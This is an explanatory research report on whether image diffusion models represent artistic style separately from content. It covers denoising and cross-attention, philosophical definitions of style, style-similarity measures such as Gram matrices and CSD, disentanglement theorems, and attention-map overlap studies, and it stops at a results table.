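# Whether artistic style is a separable internal concept in image generators

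## How does an image generator turn words into a picture, and what would make style separable?

A text-to-image generator produces a picture to match a written description, called a prompt. Most generators accept a painter's name in the prompt, so a user can ask for a cow in the style of Rembrandt, then for the same cow in the style of Monet. Style here means how a picture is made (its colour, brushwork, line and composition), and content means what it shows (its objects, people, scene and layout). The ease of swapping painters suggests that the generator represents style and content separately, but whether it does has to be tested. The answer matters to artists who want their style removed from a generator, and to developers who hope to remove dangerous concepts in the same way.

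Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025), in *The Cow of Rembrandt*, gave nearly this prompt to Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used open generator, and it produced a cow wearing clothes. Rembrandt painted many people in heavy clothing, and the generator seems to have reproduced some of that clothing along with the brushwork.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion XL is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the prompt. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that this procedure could produce high-quality pictures. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reduced the computation needed by running the procedure on a compressed version of the picture, and added a flexible way to take in text. The Stable Diffusion models build on that work.

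Given the prompt "a cow in the style of Rembrandt", a text encoder first splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. The encoder is usually a language model already trained for another purpose. Stable Diffusion 3 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX generators use two encoders, CLIP and T5, while Alibaba's Qwen-Image uses a model that handles both text and pictures, according to *DiTailed* (2026).

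Style and content can start to mix at this point. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, note that the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion processes text like a GPT model, so each token's vector can draw only on the tokens before it. In our prompt, the vector for "Rembrandt" can therefore contain information about "cow", but not the reverse. In "a Rembrandt painting of a cow", the word order is switched, so the vector for "cow" can contain information about "Rembrandt" instead.

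Next the program generates a grid of random numbers, called the latent, which is smaller than the final picture. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes Stable Diffusion 3, in which the grid is one-eighth of the picture's size in each direction, so a picture 1,024 pixels square corresponds to a grid of 128 by 128 positions with sixteen numbers at each. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025) examined what each part of a diffusion model contributes and found that these random numbers, the starting noise, affect only the composition of the image. Researchers routinely use this by keeping the noise fixed, changing one word or one part of the network, and comparing the two pictures.

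The program then removes the noise in steps. At each step, a neural network receives the noisy grid, the step number and the prompt vectors, and estimates which part of the grid is noise. The program subtracts some of that estimate and passes the slightly cleaner grid back to the network. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, while Ferrara and colleagues used 30 for each picture. After the last step, a decoder expands the grid into pixels in a single pass.

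The words reach the picture through cross-attention, an operation that many layers of the network repeat at every step. Each position in the grid produces a query, and each token produces a key and a value, all of them vectors. In the notation of Rombach and colleagues,

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The product $QK^T$ scores how well every position matches every token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a reasonable range. The softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to one, and the position then receives the weighted average of the tokens' values. A spot where a flank is forming might take most of its text information from "cow", and a dark corner might take more from "Rembrandt". Researchers can plot these weights as a heatmap for each word. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion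 Models* (2026) cautions that such maps are not ground-truth outlines of objects. They show where a word had weight, but not what the word did there.

### What the network learns, and what nobody tells it

Training runs the process backwards. The trainer takes a picture $x_0$ with its caption, picks a step $t$ at random, and adds a known amount of noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

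The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly one to nearly zero as $t$ rises. With the schedule that Ho and colleagues chose, less than one per cent of the picture's original strength is left at the last step. The network must then say what noise went in, and the objective is the average squared error of its guess:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right].$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $c$ is the encoded caption. Latent diffusion replaces $x$ with the compressed grid and leaves everything else the same.

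The training objective has no separate terms for style and content. The caption only helps the network predict what lies under the noise. If the caption mentions Rembrandt, the network makes smaller errors when it predicts brown shadow and thick paint, and also when it predicts beards, lace collars and seventeenth-century rooms. Training rewards all of these predictions by the same measure, so a prompt for a cow in Rembrandt's style could produce a cow wearing clothes. Ferrara and colleagues point out that computer vision has traditionally treated content and style as independent, whereas diffusion models are not explicitly taught that distinction.

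Recent training sets complicate this somewhat. Older captions came from the web, and Esser and colleagues note that they tended to name the subject but omit the background or composition. The team replaced half of its captions with ones written by a vision-language model, a program that describes pictures in words. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes structured captions with one field for subjects and another for medium and artistic style, and *JoyAI-Image* (2026) also gives artistic style its own field. For *MegaStyle* (2026), a dataset built around style, the instructions for content captions forbid any mention of colour, lighting, texture or brushwork. Separate style labels make it easier for a network to associate the right words with the right look, but they are only text in a caption, so the network can still store style and content mixed together if that gives the lowest error.

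One more device acts when the model runs. Left to itself, a diffusion model follows its prompt rather loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way to strengthen the prompt's hold. During training they blanked out the condition at random some of the time, so that one network learned to denoise both with it and without it. At each step of generation the program asks for both predictions and combines them:

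$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z).$$

Here $z$ is the noisy latent, and only the first prediction uses the prompt $c$. With $w=0$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction. A larger $w$ exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. Many papers write the same formula as $\epsilon_\theta(z)+s\,(\epsilon_\theta(z,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z))$, where $s=1+w$.

Ho and Salimans showed that guidance improves quality but reduces variety. Two other effects matter more for style. The difference in the brackets depends on the prompt as a whole, so turning up $s$ strengthens cow and Rembrandt together. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) also mentions over-saturated colours as an occasional side effect of guidance, so a setting meant to control how closely the image follows the prompt can also change its colour, which is part of style.

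### U-Nets, diffusion transformers and adapters

Two kinds of network do the denoising. The older is the U-Net, which shrinks the grid through a series of layers, processes it at its smallest size, and expands it again. Shortcuts carry detail from the shrinking half to the expanding half. The version Basu and colleagues studied has 70 layers, some for cross-attention, some for self-attention (in which positions in the picture exchange information), and some for local processing. The mainstream models up to about 2023, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, were U-Nets, according to *oboro* (2025).

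The newer kind is the diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into small patches and treats them as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model treats a sentence. In Stable Diffusion 3, a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image becomes 4,096 patches. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) showed that a standard transformer can replace the U-Net in a diffusion model.

Some diffusion transformers, such as PixArt-α, take in the prompt by cross-attention. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 instead put text tokens and picture tokens into one sequence and let all of them attend to each other. In a U-Net with cross-attention, the prompt vectors stay fixed, so every layer uses the same vector for "Rembrandt". In FLUX, the picture also alters the text vectors, so by the middle of the network the "Rembrandt" vector has taken in information from the unfinished picture of a cow. FLUX begins with blocks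 that have separate weights for text and picture, continues with 38 blocks that use the same weights for both, and discards the text tokens at the end.

This makes experiments harder. To withhold a painter's name from chosen layers of PixArt-α, a researcher can change the text fed to those layers. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) had to run FLUX twice, once with the name and once without it, and replace the first run's text representations with those from the second.

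FLUX also trains on a slightly different target. In a method called flow matching, it mixes the picture $x$ and noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line, $z_t=(1-t)x+t\epsilon$, and predicts the velocity $v=\epsilon-x$ instead of the noise. The change is small because the noise can be recovered from $z_t$ and $v$ as $z_t+(1-t)v$. Esser and colleagues similarly rewrite the flow objective as noise prediction. This report therefore treats FLUX as a diffusion model.

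An adapter changes what a trained model can produce without retraining all of it. The most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, while a correction of rank 8 needs only 16,000. Users train such a correction on a few pictures by one artist, and can then ask for subjects the artist never painted. The resulting small file may contain more than the artist's style, because the training objective is the same as before and doesn't separate style from subject. If all the example pictures show sunflowers, the adapter is likely to learn sunflowers too.

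### Three senses of "separable"

People who say that a generator separates style from content may mean any of three things.

Style is *separable in use* if a user can request style and content independently and vary one in the output without changing the other. Ferrara and colleagues set up their experiment along these lines, crossing 80 everyday objects with 50 artists and movements in four phrasings, for 16,000 prompts. Leaks appear as content the prompt didn't ask for, such as the clothed cow. In another case, the model added a woman to a picture of a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, a painter known for pictures of women.

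Style is *separable in representation* if identifiable layers, directions or features inside the model carry style but not content. A "direction" is a pattern of internal activity that changes one attribute of the picture when someone adds more of it. Schaerf describes how earlier generators encoded a whole picture in one short vector, so that moving the vector along a suitable direction could turn a black-and-white picture into an almost identical colour one. In diffusion models, the starting noise, the text vectors, and each layer at each step all hold part of what determines the picture, so anyone looking for style has to specify which of these they are searching.

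Style is *separable in removal* if someone can remove one style while leaving other styles and all content unchanged. Separability in one sense does not guarantee separability in another. Later sections cover what counts as the same or a different style, and how to remove one.

A model might paint any subject in Rembrandt's manner on request, even though the internal change that makes a cow look like a Rembrandt has nothing in common with the change that does it for a harbour. Style would be separable in use, but the model would contain no single "Rembrandt" representation. Another model might have an internal feature for deep shadow and warm light that carries no content and serves Rembrandt, Caravaggio and a dozen of their followers alike. Style would then be separable in representation, but removing the feature to get rid of Rembrandt's style would also worsen the model's imitations of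 the other painters.

Removal can also succeed where the other two fail. Suppose that "Rembrandt" always brings costume along with the style, and that the knowledge behind both is scattered across the whole network. Small adjustments to many weights might still suppress both without affecting Monet's style or pictures of cows. That would satisfy an engineer but tell a researcher very little about how the model represents style.

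### Which generators researchers can open

Anyone with access to a generator can test separability in use. Testing the other two senses requires the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, and the companies behind the most popular generators don't release them. OpenAI offers its current model through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and a paid programming interface. People make 4 billion images a week that way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Google's Nano Banana 2, which Journal du Net's *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026) tested against an earlier OpenAI model, is also closed.

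Researchers can download and inspect many other models, including the Stable Diffusion models, PixArt-α, SANA and some versions of FLUX. This year, Alibaba published the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model under a research licence, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1...* (2026). The Chinese company MiniMax followed in November with a model that gen-ai.news' *MiniMax H3-Image* (2026) describes as open-weight.

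The research lags well behind these releases. Ferrara and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion XL, and Basu and colleagues studied an earlier version of Stable Diffusion. Zarei and colleagues studied diffusion transformers, and noted in 2025 that there had been comparatively little research of this kind on them. Most of the evidence about where style is located in a model therefore comes from U-Nets that are at least three years old and use cross-attention and a fixed text input.

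Some newer generators do not use denoising. According to *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* (Faisal, 2026), the image model that NVIDIA released in November 2026 for non-commercial research builds a picture token by token, as a language model builds a sentence. It has no denoising steps through which to follow a style, so results about early and late steps do not automatically apply to it.

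## What counts as style, and how is it measured?

Whether the clothed cow was a mistake depends on what counts as Rembrandt's style. If the style is only deep shadow and thick paint, Stable Diffusion XL added something the prompt didn't ask for, but if the style also includes heavy costume, the cow fits the prompt. Art historians and philosophers disagreed about what counts as style long before image generators existed, and every numerical measure of style has an answer built into it.

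### Can a subject be part of a style?

In the essay *Style* (1953), the art historian Meyer Schapiro took style to mean mainly the constant form in the work of an artist or group. Schapiro described style by the forms and motifs that recur, how the artist combines them, and the overall expression that results. Subject matter, materials and technique could also characterise a group of works, but Schapiro thought them usually less distinctive, since an artist can change subject with little change in form. A painter who moves from saints to merchants may still draw hands and arrange figures in the same way.

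In *The Status of Style* (1975), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that style can't be defined as how a work presents its subject, because buildings, abstract paintings and most music have styles but no subject. When a work does have a subject, the choice of subject can be part of its style. For example, a historian who writes about military conflicts differs in style from one who writes about social change.

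For Goodman, a feature belongs to a work's style if it is part of what the work depicts, displays or expresses, and is characteristic of an author, period, place or school. Degas's ballet dancers would count. A signature or a chemical analysis of the paint may prove who made a picture, but Goodman did not consider either a feature of its style.

The disagreement changes what separability means. On Goodman's account, a tractor in the style of Degas already lacks part of the style, and removing the style completely might mean changing how a generator paints dancers. On Schapiro's account, an engineer could reasonably hope to transfer or remove the style without changing the dancers. Most experiments on image generators define style as the manner of a picture, which is closer to Schapiro's view. Art historians use the word more loosely. *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (Limpijankit, Alshomary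 and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between computer scientists and art historians, cites both thinkers and counts both form and content as part of style. It also calls style a messy concept and notes that scholars often question its value.

### Gram matrices: which features occur together

The best-known computational definition of style does not depend on where things appear in a picture. Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge proposed it in 2015 as part of neural style transfer, a method for repainting a photograph in the manner of a chosen painting. The method passes both pictures through a network already trained to recognise objects. Each layer of the network has several channels, each of which measures how strongly one visual feature, such as a patch of yellow or a curved edge, appears at each position. A layer's measurements form a matrix $F$ with one row per channel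 and one column per position. The method represents style by the Gram matrix $G=FF^T$, whose entries are sums over all positions.

Suppose a layer has two channels, one for yellow and one for curved strokes, and the picture has only two positions, left and right:

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=FF^T=\begin{pmatrix}5&11\\11&25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 5 is $1^2+2^2$, the total strength of yellow, and the 25 is the same sum for curved strokes. The 11 is $1\times3+2\times4$, which measures how much yellow and curved strokes occur in the same places. Swapping the left and right positions swaps the columns of $F$ but leaves $G$ unchanged. Swapping only the strokes, so that the strongest strokes no longer fall where the yellow is strongest, lowers the 11 to 10. The Gram matrix therefore records which features occur together, but not where. *Style Transfer*, a survey by Zhang and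 Tang (2025), describes its entries as encoding global patterns of colour and texture.

Style transfer then adjusts a new picture until two differences are small:

$$L=\alpha\sum_{\ell\in C}\tfrac12\lVert F_\ell^{\text{new}}-F_\ell^{\text{photo}}\rVert^2+\beta\sum_{\ell\in S}w_\ell\lVert G_\ell^{\text{new}}-G_\ell^{\text{painting}}\rVert^2.$$

The first sum compares the new picture with the photograph, position by position, in deep layers that respond to objects and their arrangement. The second compares the new picture's Gram matrices with the painting's in a different set of layers, most of them shallower. The weight $w_\ell$ adjusts for the size of each layer. The user chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to set the balance between preserving the photograph and matching the painting's look.

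Adaptive instance normalisation, which needs less computation, keeps only the mean and standard deviation of each channel. Zhang and Tang report that the results still look faithful. But in the example above, moving only the strokes changes neither number, so this method misses a difference that the Gram matrix records.

Composition is part of style, but $G$ discards layout, so the low horizon of a Dutch landscape leaves little trace in it. Some content also remains in $G$. If a channel responds to petals, a painting full of sunflowers will have a large entry for that channel wherever the flowers are, and style transfer may then scatter petal-like shapes over a photograph of a car park.

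### CSD: a measure learned from artists' names

Many image-recognition networks learn to ignore style. In contrastive learning, a common training method, a network learns to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture and dissimilar vectors to different pictures. The alterations usually include blurring and colour changes, so the network learns to ignore sharpness and colour. Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used the same method in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, but they flipped, resized and rotated the pictures and left colour and sharpness alone.

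This is not enough by itself, since a cow turned upside down is still a cow, so the team also used labels. They started with 12 million captioned pictures from the web and searched the captions for artists, media and movements that people often name in Stable Diffusion prompts. After dropping very common tags and near-duplicate pictures, they had 511,921 pictures with 3,840 style tags. A second part of the training loss pulls together the vectors of any two pictures that share a tag:

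$$L=L_{\text{tags}}+\lambda L_{\text{copies}},\qquad \lambda=0.2.$$

The resulting measure, CSD (Contrastive Style Descriptors), scores the likeness of two pictures by the dot product of their vectors. In training, a style is whatever global characteristics people identify with an artist or movement. Somepalli and colleagues chose this definition because it allowed them to build a dataset, and they say it is no "golden truth". It can let subject matter count as style, which fits Goodman's view that subject can be part of style. Pictures tagged with an artist who painted many subjects have little in common except their manner, but if the artist painted only Paris streets, the network can also match the pictures by recognising the streets.

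The team tested the measure on WikiArt, a collection of 80,096 pictures by 1,119 artists. For each of about 16,000 pictures, they found the most similar of the other 64,000 and counted a success if the same artist had made both. Guessing would succeed 0.09 per cent of the time. They ran a similar test on DomainNet, where the "styles" are five broad categories (clip art, infographics, paintings, photographs and sketches), so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

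| Measure | Right artist, WikiArt (%) | Right category, DomainNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gram matrix, last layer only | 25.9 | not reported |
| SSCD, built to detect copied images | 36.0 | 67.6 |
| DINO, trained on pictures without labels | 46.9 | 72.2 |
| CLIP, large version | 59.4 | 74.0 |
| CSD, large version | 64.6 | 78.3 |

The table probably understates what Gram matrices can do, because style transfer combines several layers and this test used one. CLIP's high score is more surprising, because it learned to match pictures with captions and had no special training in style, yet it came within about five points of CSD. One possible reason is that a model can do well on the WikiArt test partly by recognising subjects. If an artist often painted harbours, for example, harbours will appear in both the queries and the pictures searched. For the DomainNet test, the team guarded against this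 by choosing queries whose subjects differ from those of the pictures searched. CSD still led by about four points there, but that test involves distinctions such as sketch versus photograph, which are much easier than telling Monet from Sisley.

CSD started as a copy of CLIP and improved on it only when trained on both the tags and the altered copies. The smaller version of CLIP found the right artist 52.2 per cent of the time. Further training on the tags alone lowered this to 51.8 per cent, and training on the altered copies alone lowered it to 49.1 per cent, while training on both raised it to 56.2 per cent.

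CSD's errors show how hard it is to distinguish one artist's style from another's. It often confused Monet with Gustave Loiseau and Alfred Sisley, and Picasso with Georges Braque. Most of its errors were between artists in the same movement. Monet, Loiseau and Sisley also painted many of the same kinds of landscape, so CSD may have confused them because of their brushwork, their subjects or both.

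Somepalli and colleagues then compared the measures with 30 people who had no training in the task. Each question showed one picture and four possible matches, one of them by the same artist. The people did worse than every measure tested except SSCD. This supports using CSD to attribute pictures, but the test scored answers by authorship, so choosing a more similar-looking picture by another artist counted as an error. A tool that recognises an artist better than ordinary viewers do may find a likeness that those viewers wouldn't notice, which matters for legal tests that depend on what an audience perceives.

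### What CSD found in Stable Diffusion

The same team used CSD to test which artists Stable Diffusion 2.1 could imitate. For each of 96 artists, they averaged the CSD vectors of the artist's real paintings to get a prototype. They then prompted the generator for "a painting in the style of" that artist and measured how similar the resulting images were to the prototype. After inspecting the images, they suggested that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. These cut-offs are rules of thumb based on one generator.

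CSD gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 high scores for imitating Georges Seurat and Leonid Afremov. It gave a low score for Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator whose name was popular in prompts, although the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 imitated him well. After finishing the study, the researchers learned of a news report that version 2.1's training data left out Rutkowski's work, and they guessed that the same had happened to several other low-scoring artists. Rutkowski's low score is good evidence that CSD can detect a missing style, but weaker evidence about the cause. Version 2.1 also uses a different text encoder, and an encoder that doesn't connect an artist's name with a look would lower the score even if the artist's pictures were still in the training data.

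The team also generated pictures of a woman in each artist's style. Their scores closely tracked those for prompts with no subject, which the team took as a sign that CSD measures style more than content. Another test gave this weaker support. The team generated 4,000 pictures for each kind of prompt and used CSD to find the closest match among the tagged training pictures. The top match had the right artist's tag in 24.5 per cent of cases when the prompt had no subject, 10.8 per cent when it specified a woman, 6.4 per cent for a house and 4.9 per cent for a dog. CLIP did worse on all of these, falling to 2.3 per cent for dogs. On prompts written by real users, CLIP was slightly ahead of CSD, at 6.1 per cent against 5.7.

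Some of that fall comes from the generator. Somepalli and colleagues report in a supplement that a request for a painting in Warhol's style always produced a version of the *Marilyn Diptych*, and that Klimt's name produced *The Kiss* from different starting noise. A measure can match a near-copy of a famous picture by its subject alone. When the team asked for a woman in the style of Thomas Kinkade, a painter of cosy cottages, the generator sometimes left out the woman and painted cottages, streams or gardens. Some correct matches were also counted as errors because tags in the data were missing or misspelt. The supplement reports the same pattern for two other generators, PixArt-α and Würstchen, where CSD again scored higher than CLIP and scores were much lower for dogs.

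Somepalli and colleagues tested whether a style carries over to a new subject. Few of the artists painted many dogs, so they measured how far each artist's score fell when the prompt asked for a dog. Scores tended to fall further for artists whose own paintings were more alike, with a correlation of 0.568. They fell more for Antoine Blanchard, who painted Paris streets, and Fra Angelico, who painted religious scenes, than for Picasso and Jean Arp, whose subjects varied. Somepalli and colleagues suggest that styles generalise better when the artist painted diverse subjects. They may be right, but CSD itself could produce the same result. If Blanchard's prototype contains streets as well as brushwork, a dog will score badly even if the generator paints it exactly as Blanchard would have. Separating the two explanations would take a measure known to exclude subject matter, or judgments from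 people who know Blanchard's work.

The team also tried prompts that name two artists. The artist with the higher score usually dominated the picture, whichever name came first. Most of the pictures showed women, though no prompt specified women.

### CLIP score, LPIPS and AI judges

Researchers who edit or remove styles often report simpler measures, and each of them misses something.

A CLIP score measures how well a picture fits a text. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors, and the score is based on the cosine of the angle between them. A single score for "a cow in the style of Rembrandt" can't show which half of the prompt failed. A crisp photograph of a cow may score well just because it shows a cow. Comparing the picture with the text "Rembrandt" alone still doesn't separate style from subject matter, since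 a lace collar could raise the score just as dark shadow could.

Some evidence suggests that CLIP gives content a lot of weight. When Somepalli and colleagues used CLIP to find matches for a generated picture of a dog in the style of Van Gogh, it returned another dog, while CSD returned pictures of other subjects with a similar look. This test compared pictures with pictures, so it doesn't measure the error in a text-based CLIP score. CLIP's result on WikiArt suggests that it does contain information about style, but the score mixes style and content in unknown proportions.

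LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures how different two pictures look. Like style transfer, it passes both through a recognition network, but it compares the channels at matching positions and then averages the differences, using weights fitted to human judgments. Unlike a Gram matrix, LPIPS therefore depends on where features appear. In the two-position example, swapping left and right leaves $G$ unchanged, but the squared difference at each position is $(1-2)^2+(3-4)^2=2$ before weighting. LPIPS reports a change both when an edit moves the cow to the left but keeps the painting's manner intact and when an edit turns an oil painting into a pencil drawing, so the score alone can't be used to tell these edits apart. Because these measures respond to different things, they can rank the same methods of removing a style differently.

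Vision-language models seem to offer a way around this, because a researcher can ask one to judge the style and ignore the subject. Limpijankit and colleagues examined what two such models, Qwen3 and LLaVA-1.5, rely on when they name a style. They gave the models paintings and buildings to sort into five styles at a time, then cut each picture into 16 patches and recorded the models' internal activity for each patch. They mathematically decomposed this activity into recurring "concepts", such as dense cross-hatching or trees. A simple classifier using only these concepts could predict Qwen3's answer for a patch with up to 95 per cent accuracy. Blurring the four patches most strongly tied to a style also lowered the models' confidence in the right answer more than blurring random patches did, so the concepts contribute to the answers.

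Six art historians on the team then looked at 50 works without knowing which concepts the model had used. Of 75 concepts that the model associated strongly with its answer, they judged 22 irrelevant to that style. They rejected over 90 per cent of the randomly chosen concepts, so the model's concepts overlapped a good deal with expert opinion. The team attributes many of the disagreements to what it calls content bias. For example, the model tied trees and forests to Romanticism much more strongly than the historians did. Romantic painters often painted nature, and on Goodman's account that could be part of the style, but trees alone didn't make the historians think of Romanticism. A model with this bias might classify an altered picture as still Romantic because it still contains a forest.

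The historians are also an imperfect standard, since they agreed only moderately with one another on the style of the 50 works (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and with WikiArt's labels (0.55 on average). The choices were also broad movements such as Baroque and Realism, so the study doesn't establish how well such models or historians would judge the style of a single living illustrator.

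### What can a network learn from pictures alone?

All of these measures depend on someone's choice of labels, layers or alterations. Letting a network learn to separate style from content on its own might avoid this. Researchers call a representation disentangled if each part corresponds to one factor behind the data, so that changing an image's style, for example, changes only the style part.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that data alone can't guarantee this. Suppose that independent hidden factors $z_1,\dots,z_d$ generate the pictures, with $d$ greater than one. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while

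$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j}\neq0\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere. In other words, every new factor depends on all of the old ones.

A simple case has one number for content, $c$, and one for style, $s$, each following a standard bell curve independently of the other. Now define

$$a=\frac{c+s}{\sqrt2},\qquad b=\frac{c-s}{\sqrt2}.$$

These also follow independent standard bell curves, and anyone who has $a$ and $b$ can recover $c$ and $s$. A generator that starts from $a$ and $b$ can therefore produce the same pictures, with the same frequencies, as one that starts from $c$ and $s$. But changing $a$ alone changes both the content and the style. A learner can't determine from the pictures alone which description is right.

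The proof covers independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It doesn't rule out methods with suitable built-in assumptions, so the team trained more than 12,000 models to see how well existing methods worked in practice, using six methods and seven simple datasets, including one with backgrounds cut from Munch's *The Scream*. The random starting point and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method, and the team found no reliable way to identify good models without labels. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), also reports that the standard measures of disentanglement don't always classify the same things as disentangled.

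Text-to-image generators train on captions as well as pictures, so the theorem does not rule out a clean separation inside them. But it implies that any such separation has to come from the captions, the design of the network or some regularity in the data.

A built-in assumption can also produce a separation that nobody would recognise as artistic style. In *Rethinking Content and Style*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2021) defined content as the factors that matter most for reconstructing the pictures in a dataset, and style as the rest. On photographs of faces, their method separated the two without labels, but content was the direction the head faced and style was the person's identity.

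### Pairs of pictures, and where the boundary falls

A learner can do better if it receives pairs of pictures in which one thing stays the same. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, considered pairs $x=f(c,s)$ and $\tilde x=f(c,\tilde s)$, where the content $c$ is identical and the style may differ. They proved that a network $g$ recovers the content if it minimises

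$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert^2\right]-H(g(x)).$$

The first term penalises the network for giving the two pictures different vectors. If $g$ depended on style at all, some pairs would differ and the penalty would be above zero. A network could avoid the penalty by giving every picture the same vector, so the second term rewards entropy, or spreading the vectors out as much as possible. The best way to satisfy both terms is to keep all of the content and none of the style. The proof assumes, among other things, that no two combinations of content and style produce the same picture, that the network has the right number of dimensions, and that every aspect of style has some chance of changing between the two pictures.

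In this theorem, "content" means whatever stays the same across the pair, so whoever chooses the pairs decides what is content and what is style. Von Kügelgen and colleagues showed this with computer-generated pictures of objects such as teapots and dragons under coloured lights. They trained networks on altered copies of the pictures, then tested how well they could predict each property from the resulting vectors, with 1 meaning perfectly and 0 not at all. When the copies differed in colour, the background's colour was style and scored 0.01, while the object's position scored 0.61. When the copies were large crops of the picture, the background's colour was content and scored 1.00, while the object's position scored 0.09.

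CSD uses the same principle with the roles reversed. Pictures with the same artist's tag share a manner and usually differ in subject, so the network keeps the manner. But the theorem would require every aspect of the subject to have some chance of changing between pictures, and Blanchard's Paris streets barely change. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the style vector will exclude the streets. Training on rotated copies raises a similar problem. Somepalli and colleagues include composition and perspective in their definition of style, yet they reward the network for treating a painting and a copy turned on its side as alike.

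Artists often adapt their style to their subject. A painter may use deeper shadow for portraits than for landscapes, for example. This doesn't prevent a network from recovering content, because the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues allows style to depend on content. In a simulation where it did, their network's vectors predicted content almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. They also predicted style with a score of 0.80, compared with 0.06 when all the factors were independent. Some of that rise is unavoidable, because knowing that a picture is a portrait helps predict how deep its shadow is.

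Recovering the style is harder. In *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations*, Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) proved that a network can recover individual aspects of style as well as content, but only if style and content are independent in the altered pictures. They are independent if they were so in the original pictures, or if the alteration completely replaces the original style, for instance by giving every picture a randomly chosen depth of shadow. If the alteration only makes the existing shadow a little lighter or darker, portraits that started out darker than landscapes stay darker, and the proof no longer applies. Eastwood and colleagues call this arguably the most realistic case and say that recovering the style then seems infeasible.

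Suppose the depth of shadow is $s=c+u$, where $c$ is the amount expected for the subject and $u$ is the painter's departure from it. The network could record either $s$ or $u$, since either one, combined with the content, is enough to reconstruct the picture. But the training objective rewards representations that don't overlap, and only $s$ overlaps with the content, so Eastwood and colleagues expect the network to find $u$ instead. If a painter reserves the deepest shadow for portraits, $u$ would leave out that habit, which an art historian might consider the most characteristic part of the style.

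## Do style words and subject words act on different parts and stages of the picture?

CSD and CLIP scores compare finished pictures. Researchers have also studied how a picture forms. They have looked at which parts of the image each prompt word affects, and at which denoising steps changing the wording still alters the picture. If a generator separates style from content, a painter's name and a subject word might affect different parts of the image or act at different steps.

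### Where the words carry weight

Each word has its own cross-attention weights in every layer at every step. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) made a single map for each word by enlarging all of its weights to the size of the picture and adding them together. The maps are fairly accurate for nouns. The team compared them with objects traced by hand in pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0. The average intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together, was about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match.

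Ferrara and colleagues made these maps for their 16,000 Stable Diffusion XL prompts. They turned each map into a mask by keeping only the positions above a threshold, usually 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then measured the IoU of the subject's mask and the style's mask. Any two words in a prompt may overlap somewhat, so they also calculated a baseline: the average IoU of all pairs that combine either the subject or the style with some other word, such as "painting" or "a". Their difference score is

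$$\Delta=\text{mIoU}_B-\text{IoU}_{CS},$$

where $\text{mIoU}_B$ is the baseline and $\text{IoU}_{CS}$ is the overlap of content and style. Suppose the picture has 100 squares, the cow's mask covers 30, the style's mask covers 60, and they share 10. Together they cover 80, so their IoU is 10/80, or 0.125. If the baseline is 0.4, $\Delta$ is 0.275. A positive score means that subject and style overlap less than other pairs of words do, and a negative score means that they overlap more.

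The overlap of subject and style averaged 0.64 standard deviations below the baseline, a gap that was statistically significant at every threshold the team tried. The phrasing of the prompt made little difference, but the choice of subject and style mattered a good deal.

| | Highest average Δ | Lowest average Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | giraffe 0.43, banana 0.39 | bed 0.04, person 0.03 |
| Artist | Dürer 0.35, Sargent 0.33 | Kirchner 0.09, Rembrandt −0.07 |
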